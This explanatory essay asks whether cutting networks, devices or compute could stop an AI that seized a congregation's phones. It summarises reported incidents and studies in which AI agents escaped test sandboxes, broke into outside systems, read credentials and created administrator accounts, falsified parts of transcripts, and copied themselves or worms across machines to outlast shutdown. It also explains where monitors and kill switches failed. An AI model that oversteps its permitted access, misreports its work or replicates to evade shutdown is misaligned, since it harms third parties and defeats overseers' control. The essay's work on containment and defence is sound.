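# Could an AI that took over phones and spoke to a congregation be stopped by cutting network and device access?

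## What it would take for an AI to speak through a congregation's phones

People debate whether they could shut down an AI that acts outside its operators' control. In one hypothetical case, an AI takes over the phones of people gathered for worship and uses the phones to speak to them, and someone tries to stop it by cutting off networks and devices. Such a remedy is usually called a kill switch, meaning any mechanism kept ready to stop a system or device quickly. Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security specialist at the University of Toronto, gave the news agency AFP a narrower definition in a report that ran as NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*. He uses the term for the ability to interrupt the actions of an AI agent, a program that can carry out a task with many steps on its own.

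In 2026, AI agents entered computers without authorisation. In July, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), programs running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal company test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported four incidents involving its own models, and a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations whose instructions described a simulation without internet access. These cases make it credible that an agent could enter a machine without permission. They are weaker evidence about phones, because they arose from hacking exercises and the targets were organisations' systems.

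Suppose 300 people sit in a hall, each with a phone turned on, some using the hall's Wi-Fi and the rest a mobile network. A voice starts preaching from all 300 phones at once, and perhaps answers people who talk back. Nobody present started it. Someone can unplug the router, the congregation can turn off their phones, and someone can call the mobile operator or the company whose model this seems to be. Which of these would help depends mostly on where the AI is running, and the people in the hall can't tell that from the sound.

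### What has happened so far

AI has already preached, by invitation, to a congregation of about this size. On 9 June 2023, more than 300 people attended a 40-minute Lutheran service at St. Paul's church in Fürth, Bavaria. ChatGPT had largely produced the service, including the sermon, prayers and music. Jonas Simmerlein, the University of Vienna theologian who arranged it, estimated ChatGPT's share at about 98 per cent, according to *Can chatbots be ministers?* (2023), an Associated Press report published by Global News. Four avatars led the service from a screen above the altar, using equipment that the organisers had set up and could have switched off.

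The avatars at Fürth could not react when people laughed. A sermon that doesn't respond to its listeners can be recorded in advance, stored on a phone and played without a network connection. Only a voice that answers people needs a model running somewhere while it speaks.

Other clergy have tried similar things. St. Paul's in Helsinki held a mostly AI-made service in 2025, and one worshipper found it entertaining but distant, according to Value the Markets' *What one Finnish church learned from creating a service*. *From churches to chatbots* (Richter, 2026) describes an AI Jesus avatar in the confessional of a Swiss chapel, and a Houston rabbi who played his congregation a recorded sermon in 2023 and revealed only later that AI had generated it. After the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, a Phoenix pastor played a one-minute message in an AI version of Kirk's voice, according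 to Axios' *AI arrives at church*. Newsday reports that at least three churches played the same clip, and that the congregations applauded even though their pastors had made clear that it was AI. So the 300 might keep listening even if they were told that the voice is artificial.

People have also used AI to deceive believers. OECD's *AI-Generated Saint Paisios Scam Defrauds Greek Faithful* (2026) reports that scammers used fake videos of Saint Paisios to send Greek worshippers to fraudulent shopping sites. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists deepfakes of Pope Leo XIV that deliver false sermons. In these cases, humans used AI to make the material, and believers saw it on websites and social media without anything taking over their phones.

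A search of the web and news reports found no case of an AI seizing worshippers' phones. The nearest real event, in which the press reported no role for AI, began on Saturday, 28 February 2026. As US and Israeli strikes hit Tehran, attackers began sending messages through BadeSaba, a prayer-time app with more than 5 million downloads. Gerut (2026) reports in *Cyber retaliation from Iran is a problem for U.S. companies* that the first alerts announced "Help has arrived!" and called for a "People's Army", and that surrender instructions for members of the Revolutionary Guard followed on Sunday. Saturday's messages went out within half an hour, the first at 9:52 a.m. and another at 10:02, according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Lay down your weapons’*. Downloads are a poor measure of how many phones received the messages, so the size of the audience is uncertain.

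The BadeSaba attack shows that an attacker can send a message to many worshippers at once, apparently without breaking into each phone. Olejnik (2026), in *Information warfare in Iran*, treats it as a hijacking of push-notification infrastructure, the service that lets an app put a message on a phone's screen. He had described the risk in a book two years earlier. Antipov (2026), in *Телефоны орали даже в беззвучном режиме*, reports that hackers in Brazil sent a false civil-defence alert through an official channel in June 2026, and that it sounded even on silenced phones.

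### What an AI system consists of

An AI model is a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run it. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion of these numbers, called parameters, and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion.

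The file of weights does nothing by itself. Running the model to produce output, called inference, takes memory, processors and power for as long as it continues. Even then, a language model only produces text. To send a notification or log in to a server, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and so makes it an agent. The harness and the weights can be on different machines. For instance, a harness on a cheap rented server can send each request to a model in a data centre, and the agent stops if either the harness or the model stops.

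GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run them without the developer's consent, and the developer cannot recall them. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can stop running the model for everyone, provided no person or agent has copied the weights elsewhere.

### Four places to cut

Four things have to work for the voice to come out of a phone in the hall. A machine has to run the model, which may be a server in a data centre, a hijacked computer somewhere else or one of the phones. A network has to carry the output from that machine to the hall, over internet lines and then through a mobile mast or the Wi-Fi router. A channel has to get the output onto the phones, such as an app's notification service, a phone call or malicious software already on the device. And the phones have to be on, with a working loudspeaker or screen.

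BadeSaba is a good example of why the network and the channel should be considered separately. The internet was working normally, and whoever controlled the app's notifications could have shut off that one channel without affecting anything else on users' phones. Cutting the network would have stopped the messages, but also calls for help and news of the strikes. Different people also control each point where access could be cut. A data-centre operator controls the machine, telecom companies and the owner of the hall control the network, an app company may control the channel, and the phones belong to 300 separate people.

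### Three arrangements

Where the model runs decides which of these cuts does what.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | What silences a live voice in the hall | What ends the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote model | A data centre; the phones only carry its messages | Cutting the machine, the network, the channel or all 300 phones | Cutting the machine |
| Copies on servers | Machines outside its operator's control, with the phones as outlets | Cutting the network at the hall, the channel or all 300 phones | Cutting every machine that holds a copy |
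| Copies on phones | The phones themselves | Cutting all 300 phones | Clearing every phone that holds a copy, in the hall or elsewhere |

A remote model is comparatively easy to stop. Papernot told AFP that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it the computing power it needs. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system that its operator fully controls, NDTV reports. He thinks it is much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines. This can happen before the AI has copied itself anywhere. An agent in a data centre might have left a script on another server that sends out recorded sermons on a timer. Or it might have put malicious software on the 300 phones, turning them into a botnet, a set of compromised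 devices controlled from one place. Stopping the model would remove the controller, but the script would keep sending sermons and the phones would still be open to whoever found them next.

Once an AI has copies running on other servers, its operator can no longer stop it just by switching it off. RepliBench, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues' set of tests for autonomous replication, covers four things an AI would need to do to get this far: obtain resources such as money or accounts, get hold of model weights, install itself on new computers, and stay there for a long time. If the model is open-weight, getting the weights is trivial because the file is already public. If one server fails, another copy can take over the channel, so the voice need not be interrupted. The network therefore has to be cut at the hall, where all the copies' messages arrive. This works as well as it does against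 a remote model, but every copy goes on running.

If every phone has its own copy of the AI, cutting the network won't stop the speech, because each phone runs the model itself and plays the output through its own loudspeaker. In a hall with 300 such phones, all 300 phones would keep playing the speech after the router was unplugged and the mast shut down. If only a few phones held the model and passed the speech on to the rest, cutting the links between them would silence the others. Cutting the network would also make it harder for the copies to reach phones outside the hall.

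Nobody has publicly shown this last arrangement working from end to end, and it would require a model small enough to run on a phone. The closest work is Zhou and Freeman (2026), *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study of an AI worm. A worm is software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. This kind would carry its weights along, or download them again from a public site, and run inference on the devices it infected. In one experiment, GLM-5.2 spread an AI installation across eight emulated Android devices in four out of five trials. Tom's Hardware points out, however, that GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices and ran on a separate server throughout, and that it installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. Switching off that server would have ended the copying. The experiment therefore combined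 two of the arrangements, a capable remote model and weaker ones on the devices, and a real attack on a congregation could do the same. Stopping it would then require cutting access at the server to end the spread and at the phones to end the speech.

### Silencing, containment and eradication

"Stopping" the AI can mean silencing, containing, or eradicating it. Silencing it ends the voice in the hall. Containing it prevents it from acting or spreading further, even if copies survive. Eradicating it means finding and removing every copy, so that people can safely have their access back.

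Silencing the AI, containing it and eradicating it are separate tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. If all 300 people turn off their phones, they silence the AI within a minute or two, but copies on servers can still call another congregation. If instead the copies are on the phones and someone isolates the building completely, the AI is contained but still preaching. Eradication usually takes longest. Mirai, an earlier botnet, gives some idea of the gap between containment and eradication. When internet providers quarantined customers with infected devices, 92 per cent of the infections were gone after 14 days, against 74 per cent without notification, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). A quarantine can immediately stop a device from infecting others, but 8 per cent of the infections remained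 after two weeks. Mirai was ordinary malware with no model behind it, so these figures don't show how an AI might respond to a quarantine.

The word "eradication" fits a remote model less well, because the operator would normally keep the weights after stopping the system and could start it again. Before restoring access, people would want assurance that nothing the system created is still running elsewhere.

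People disagree about whether cutting access would work. Some say it would, because whoever controls the computers and services behind a particular AI can turn it off, as AFP noted in a report run by NDTV. Others say it would fail once the AI had copied itself, because "there's no centralized point to shut off", as Zhou and Freeman put it. A third group favors graded measures prepared in advance. This is in line with the advice from Anthropic's study, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, to harden systems against such replicators and also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

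## The view that cutting access would stop it

The case for cutting access rests on the fact that an AI model does nothing unless a computer is running it. Answering people in the hall requires inference for every sentence, and somebody controls the processors, power and connection needed for that. If the model runs remotely, the data centre's operator could stop the sermon without touching any of the 300 phones.

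### The argument from dependence on computing power

A model cannot save up computing power for later. An AI that loses its processors halfway through a sermon cannot finish it, however capable it is. A more capable AI may be better at avoiding a cut, but after the cut it is only a file on a disk. More capable models also tend to need more computing power, because they are usually larger. GLM-5.2, for example, can run in far fewer places than Llama 3.1 8B.

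Papernot's point about denying an agent computing power and Abbass's about shutting down a centralised system both rest on this dependence. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, puts the case most strongly. He told USA Today that a kill switch for a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", because it could mean pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking internet access.

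Vermeer limits the claim to a place, Abbass to an operator with full control, and Papernot to an agent that hasn't acted beyond its initial environment. NDTV reports that Thierry Poibeau, of the French National Centre for Scientific Research, calls the image of a single button for switching off AI misleading, because an enormous number of companies run different software and services. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to switch off AI in general, but the people in the hall only need somebody to stop one system.

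In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Billy Hurley asks whether an agent that can escape its permitted environment could also turn off the kill switch. The answer depends on the kind of switch.

A stop command is software that travels over machines the agent may have broken into. On 19 July 2026, agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security-monitoring tool, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Stolen credentials don't help an agent against a circuit breaker that somebody pulls by hand. The argument is strongest for physical cuts, but they also stop the most unrelated work.

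### What an operator can cut

An operator would normally begin by revoking keys and accounts. A key is a secret string that a program sends to prove it may use a service. Suppose the preacher is a program that runs on a rented server and sends requests to a company's model. If the company revokes the key, the next request fails and the voice stops, while every other customer keeps their service.

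The harness is still running, though. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can switch to another company's model when one connection fails. A harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet, so he thinks only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch works. That seems too strong for the case in the hall, because the harness needs access to each model it switches to, and the owner of the server it runs on can shut that server down. But the first company may not be able to stop the sermon on its own.

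Revoking access is easier if the operator has prepared for it. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital-security company, advises giving each agent workload its own identity, so that an administrator can withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others. IT Brew reports that Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, a cybersecurity company, recommends credentials that expire after a set time. These credentials stop working even if nobody has noticed a problem.

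Stopping inference goes further. The operator ends the processes that run the model, so it produces no new words or commands, whatever keys the harness holds. Anything the model has already started may continue. OpenAI explains that in some training and evaluation runs, a model acts in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. A program the model started in a sandbox could keep running after inference stops, until somebody shuts down the sandbox too. In the hall, the voice would no longer answer anyone, but a sermon already stored on the phones could play to the end.

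Blocking outgoing traffic keeps the model's output from getting out, but the model keeps running. The phones go quiet if everything they play comes from the blocked machines. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Such a block doesn't stop an agent from acting on other machines inside the blocked network, or stop a script the agent has already left on a server outside it.

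If the operator can't tell which program is responsible, or suspects a gap in the block, it can isolate the whole data centre by cutting all its outside connections. The model can keep running inside, but it can't communicate with anyone outside. Everyone else who uses the data centre also loses service, and engineers who manage the machines remotely may lock themselves out.

Cutting a data centre's power stops its processors, as long as the backup supply goes off too. Machines elsewhere keep running, so a service that runs in several data centres needs the same cut at each. Papernot told AFP that computing power becomes harder to use as a kill switch as more institutions and businesses depend on AI, because their legitimate work would stop too. Vermeer doubts that operators would use the switch if they aren't liable for the damage from leaving a system on. That problem bears on the kill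 switch bills now before the US Congress.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used several of these measures in July 2026 while running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. METR evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

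According to OpenAI, agents reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July (all times UTC) and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, eight days and seven hours after the agents first obtained the data. Staff began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. The alert concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff did not connect it with Hugging Face until 20 July.

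In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, took full control of one of OpenAI's servers and created an administrator account. The only event OpenAI lists after 17:37 is its own staff deleting that account at 00:55 on 20 July. This is decent evidence that ending the runs stopped the agents' activity, but it comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's response.

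Clearing up took longer, and even on its own machines OpenAI needed ten days to get from the first stop to the last. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then blocked the test from running and temporarily cut off all outgoing network access for its research workloads. It also arranged to remove files that agents had stored in an account with another company, because stopping runs would not have deleted them. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload that used the main model's family. On 29 July they shut down one more checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training, which had been running with little traffic.

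The attack on Hugging Face was over before any of this happened. The last recovered action in Hugging Face's technical timeline was at 14:14 on 13 July, six days before OpenAI began stopping anything. METR found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July and doesn't know why. If those runs had reached a time limit, the agents stopped because they lost their computing power, much as the argument from dependence predicts, but nobody had decided to stop them.

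Hugging Face was also cutting access from its side. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It did this without knowing whose model was behind the attack. The intrusion may have ended because of these measures, because the runs ended, or both. In any case, the victim of an attack can cut off an AI's access to the victim's systems without any control over the AI.

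Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Two weeks later, agents were inside Hugging Face.

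The 5 July episode is the most instructive of these because OpenAI did cut off some access. Agents' activity had knocked out an internal software server, so staff took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. OpenAI had closed only one route, so the models were still free to look for another, and agents reached the public internet less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

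OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Such records may not be fully reliable, however. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July,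 and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

Anthropic stopped the evaluations within a day of suspecting a problem, but this was 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest breach, depending on the date in April. The review looked back at earlier runs, so stopping the evaluations prevented new breaches but couldn't interrupt the ones the review had found.

The three breaches ended differently. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking in all four of its runs, even after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. An internal research model stopped its attack once it reached the same conclusion. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour.

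PyPI removed the package faster than OpenAI or Anthropic stopped anything in these cases. The removal cut off a channel but did nothing to the model, and 15 systems had already downloaded and run the package. An app company could perhaps withdraw a malicious update to a prayer app just as quickly, but the update would remain on phones that had already installed it.

Anthropic concedes that its automatic reviews generally covered only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. It has since deployed a real-time monitor. When the monitor detects an attempt to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This would remove most of the delay in responding if the monitor recognises the behaviour and the automatic stop works.

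### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run that was supposed to have no live internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's report, puts the manual stop about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the reviewer acknowledged it immediately, the run continued for up to about two and three-quarter hours after the breach.

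This was much faster than in July, and the agent seems to have done little harm. The case is still a problem for anyone who relies on a kill switch, because the operator had the right machine, a correct alert and a way to stop the run, yet the run continued for hours. OpenAI later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had checked that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

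Two decisions by OpenAI partly counter Vermeer's doubt that operators would use the switch. OpenAI accepted a broad pause in September. It had also paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). But pausing internal work is easier than cutting off paying customers, so neither decision is strong evidence of what an operator would do if it had to cut them off.

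### Whether an operator would be fast enough

| Case | First known breach | Operator learns of it | Operator stops the runs | Breach to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July, 04:38 UTC | Alert on 19 July, 12:03 UTC | From 19 July, 17:37 UTC | 8 days 13 hours |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April (earliest) | 23–24 July | 23 July, all cybersecurity evaluations | 12 to 16 weeks |
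| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert | About 2.75 hours |

The AI-made service in Fürth lasted 40 minutes. If an operator acted as quickly as OpenAI did in its fastest stop described here, the stop would come about two hours after a sermon of that length had finished. The operator might still stop the AI before it spoke to another congregation.

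The 300 people in the hall would notice the voice immediately, which gives them one advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, but they would have trouble finding the right operator. Hugging Face had security staff and more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and on 16 July it still didn't know which model had attacked it. It found out on 20 July, when OpenAI got in touch about stolen credentials and the two companies compared their findings. A pastor would have much less evidence, and could easily call the wrong company by going by which model the voice sounded like.

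A commercial model might get caught sooner. Both companies point out that the models in the July cases were running without the usual safeguards, and that the safeguards on their released products would have blocked or flagged the behaviour. This supports the view, at least for the stage when an AI breaks into phones. The safeguards help less if the AI has gained access to an app's notification account and sends sermons through it, because a sermon doesn't look like a cyberattack.

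I would put more weight on another pattern in these cases.

In each case, the operator believed that a network restriction was already in place, but the restriction had a gap. Blocking traffic is therefore a poor measure to rely on alone. Stopping inference had the effect that the argument from dependence predicts, and it did not require isolating a data centre or cutting its power.

Cutting access worked because the models ran on machines their operators controlled. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself to an outside machine during the three breaches, and OpenAI could lock down its research model's weights because it held them. Neither company would have had that control over a copy on someone else's server.

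## The view that cutting access fails once the system has copied itself

A copy on someone else's server still needs processors and power, and the server's owner can shut it down. But stopping every copy gets harder as the number of owners grows. If the AI has installed itself on 20 machines with different owners, all 20 have to find out that they are hosting it, believe it and act. Suppose each owner has a 95 per cent chance of doing all this, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 do is then about 36 per cent (0.95^20). In the other 64 per cent of cases, at least one copy keeps running, and if it can spread again, it may reinfect machines that have already been cleared.

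People who hold this view can accept that an AI needs a computer to do anything. They argue that once it has copied itself, nobody can take away all the computers it runs on. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, write that "there is no single off switch" once an agent has left the machines it started on and begun to replicate.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion on governance grounds in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They use the term "rogue replication" for an agent that copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, so that it keeps running after its assigned task ends. They argue that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere on the open internet. A company can cap how much its own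 agents spend and how many instances they run, but those caps do little about a copy running on someone else's machine at that person's expense.

### What an AI can copy

An AI that "copies itself" may copy its weights, its harness or only its instructions, and different people can stop the copy in each case.

A copy that includes the weights, the harness and the inference software no longer needs the machine it came from, but it is large. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, take up about 119 gigabytes, according to Air and colleagues. The receiving machine also needs enough memory on its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models.

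A harness is tiny by comparison, and Thinh Nguyen regards it as the part that matters. He told USA Today that a model without its harness has no personality and therefore can't go rogue. He compares the model to an actor whom an understudy can replace. The harness can also be spread over several computers. On this account, a company that shuts down its model leaves the preacher's harness in place, and the harness can run on another model.

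The harness still needs access to any commercial model that stands in for the original. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that one of the dangers Anthropic describes is a copy that steals people's credentials to get this access. The model's supplier can cut off such a copy if it recognises what the copy is doing, but no supplier can cut off a harness that uses an open-weight model on a hijacked machine.

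An agent can also pass on a goal without moving any software. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether one AI agent could persuade others to adopt a belief and spread it further. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. The researchers instructed one of them to spread a belief, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI over humans, and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as converted if its memory file clearly advocated the belief. In one run, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 took up the cause of whales and founded a "cetacean acoustic preservation project".

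DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model were susceptible to the belief in AI supremacy, but Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt it. Agents write the belief into their memory files, so it can survive a restart that wipes everything else they were working with. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune, and the belief seldom spread far when the first agent could reach only one other. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

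This could matter in the hall if the phones had AI assistants that read incoming messages and could send their own. There would be no copied weights to find on any server. But the companies behind the assistants could add the warning to all of them, so this is the easiest kind of copying to stop.

| What the agent copies | What the copy needs from elsewhere | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and harness | Nothing, once it runs on a suitable machine | The owner of that machine |
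| Harness only, with a company's model | Access to the model | The owner of the machine or the model's supplier |
| Harness only, with a model on a hijacked machine | A connection to the hijacked machine | The owner of either machine |
| Instructions to other agents | Agents that accept them | Whoever runs those agents |

### From one server to the next

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI-safety organisation, tested the fullest kind of copying. They gave an agent a single prompt to break into a named server and install a complete, working model there, then gave it no further help. The machines were virtual, on an isolated network, and the researchers had built the target with one easy flaw and no defences. They counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered a request.

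| Model | Whose weights it copied | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 28 of 48 runs (58%) | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 36 of 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 37 of 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 35 of 36 (97%) | 29 (81%) |

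Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, could already break into this target every time, but it usually failed to move a very large file and get a model running on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4.6 came out nine months later, and nearly all of its improvement was in these later steps. OpenAI's models show a similar jump. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never left a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 36 runs.

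None of the Claude or GPT models copied itself. Their developers don't release the weights, so the agents installed Qwen's weights, which the researchers had placed on the starting machine. This makes the 81 per cent less alarming as a measure of self-replication, but it is a problem for anyone relying on the operator to shut the system down. If the preacher were a commercial model that had installed Qwen on other servers, its company could switch off the commercial model, but the Qwen copies would carry on with whatever instructions they had, perhaps preaching less well.

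All these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, and its success rate falls to 15 per cent if refusals count as failures. Refusals were erratic. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in none of 114 runs against one target and in 78 per cent of 421 runs against later ones. An operator could hardly rely on refusals to stop a chain of copies.

To see whether copies could make further copies, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, installed itself there and launched the copy. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had a different flaw, and the original prompt contained no attack code and no information about the later targets. The copy in India was working when the researchers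 ended the experiment. Switching off the Canadian server after the first hop would not have stopped the rest, because every copy ran on its own weights.

One successful chain doesn't show how often such chains would succeed. The researchers also measured single hops with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. It succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts at the first hop, which started from the researchers' own machine. For the second and third hops, which started from copies that an agent had installed, the rates were 9 and 6 per cent. An agent with only one try at each hop would therefore complete all three about once in a thousand attempts, but outside an experiment nothing limits an agent to one try.

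The targets were also much easier than a real company's servers. Air and colleagues point out that real servers usually have firewalls and intrusion detection, and rarely keep login details where the test targets did. They also named the machine to attack in their prompt. They think the main bottleneck in the wild would probably be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and have a flaw that current open-weight models can exploit. But the newest commercial model they tested dates from March 2026, and success rates had been rising quickly.

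### A worm that shares its computing power

An experiment at the University of Toronto came closer to an outbreak. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they released an AI worm from one attacking machine and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and put a running copy on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. Copies produced further copies for up to seven generations. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, told AFP that denying an agent computing power would stop it.

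The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU, and the researchers did not retrain it. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The others failed mostly because it wrote faulty code for a sensible plan. But when one copy failed against a difficult machine, another copy tried later with a different approach. Such retries are the best answer to the one-in-a-thousand odds in the Palisade chain, because those odds are a poor guide to a system that can repeat every step until it works.

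Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat of self-replicating AI less novel than it seems. That is fair about the lack of an off switch, since ordinary worms have spread from machine to machine for decades. But each ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and Guan and colleagues explain that defenders have therefore been able to interrupt its spread by patching the flaws it exploits. The Toronto worm devised an attack for each machine it met, so after one flaw is patched it can still look for others. The researchers also gave it public information about flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to exploit them.

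Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs. A copy on a machine without one can't run the model, so it sends requests to a copy on a GPU machine and carries out the responses. If that GPU machine is overloaded or goes offline, the requests go to another. The congregation's phones could fill the role of the machines without GPUs. A phone would need only a harness and a connection, because a hijacked server would run the model.

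Guan and colleagues go too far in concluding that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm. If defenders disable every GPU machine the worm can reach, the copies on all the other machines have no model to reason with. In this network, defenders would have to disable up to five machines and cut the connection to any hijacked GPUs the worm was using outside it, which is a much smaller task than finding 20 copies. The copies on the other machines would remain, and could start again if they regained access to a model.

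The experiment can't settle how well the worm would survive such a cut, because the 15 main runs did not depend on computing power the worm had captured. To save hardware, the researchers had a shared pool of GPUs do the reasoning. In separate tests, the worm set up its model on a newly captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts (69 per cent), so the parts of a self-sustaining worm worked.

The test conditions also strongly favoured the worm. Each of the 33 machines had at least one flaw it could exploit, and each could reach all the others. No antivirus software, active firewall or other live defence was running. The researchers had also given the harness ready-made tools for installing copies, which helps to explain why the worm installed itself on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. Even so, it took days to spread. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would mix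 vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, and that they did not test whether the worm could find the few weak ones or avoid detection.

The researchers' own precautions are a small piece of evidence that cutting access can contain an AI that copies itself, provided that the block surrounds all the copies and is out of their reach. The worm rewrote its own code on several occasions to get past a local obstacle, so the researchers did not rely on any barrier inside a machine it could control. They blocked outgoing traffic from the computers that hosted the virtual machines. The worm could not reach those host computers, and it never left the laboratory.

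### Why the model's supplier could not stop it

Revoking a key or stopping inference works when each request passes through the computers of the company that hosts the model. In the Toronto design, the worm runs publicly available weights on machines it has captured, so no request passes through such a company, and the model's developer gets no notice and cannot switch the model off.

The training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is copied along with its weights. But whoever controls the machine controls everything the model receives, and Guan and colleagues warn that such an attacker can get round the refusals. Cutting off the attacker's money wouldn't help much either, since the worm runs on other people's hardware and electricity. The researchers kept it from using any commercial AI accounts it might find, to show that it could do without them. They conclude that even perfect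 controls at the AI suppliers would be "structurally irrelevant" to its spread.

This view applies to an AI that copies its own weights from one machine to the next. Some of the agents in the Palisade experiment instead chose to download Qwen's weights from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it. A site that hosts model files could block such downloads. That would slow the agents that rely on the site, but most of the successful copies in the experiment came directly from the previous machine.

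### Phones were not part of these experiments

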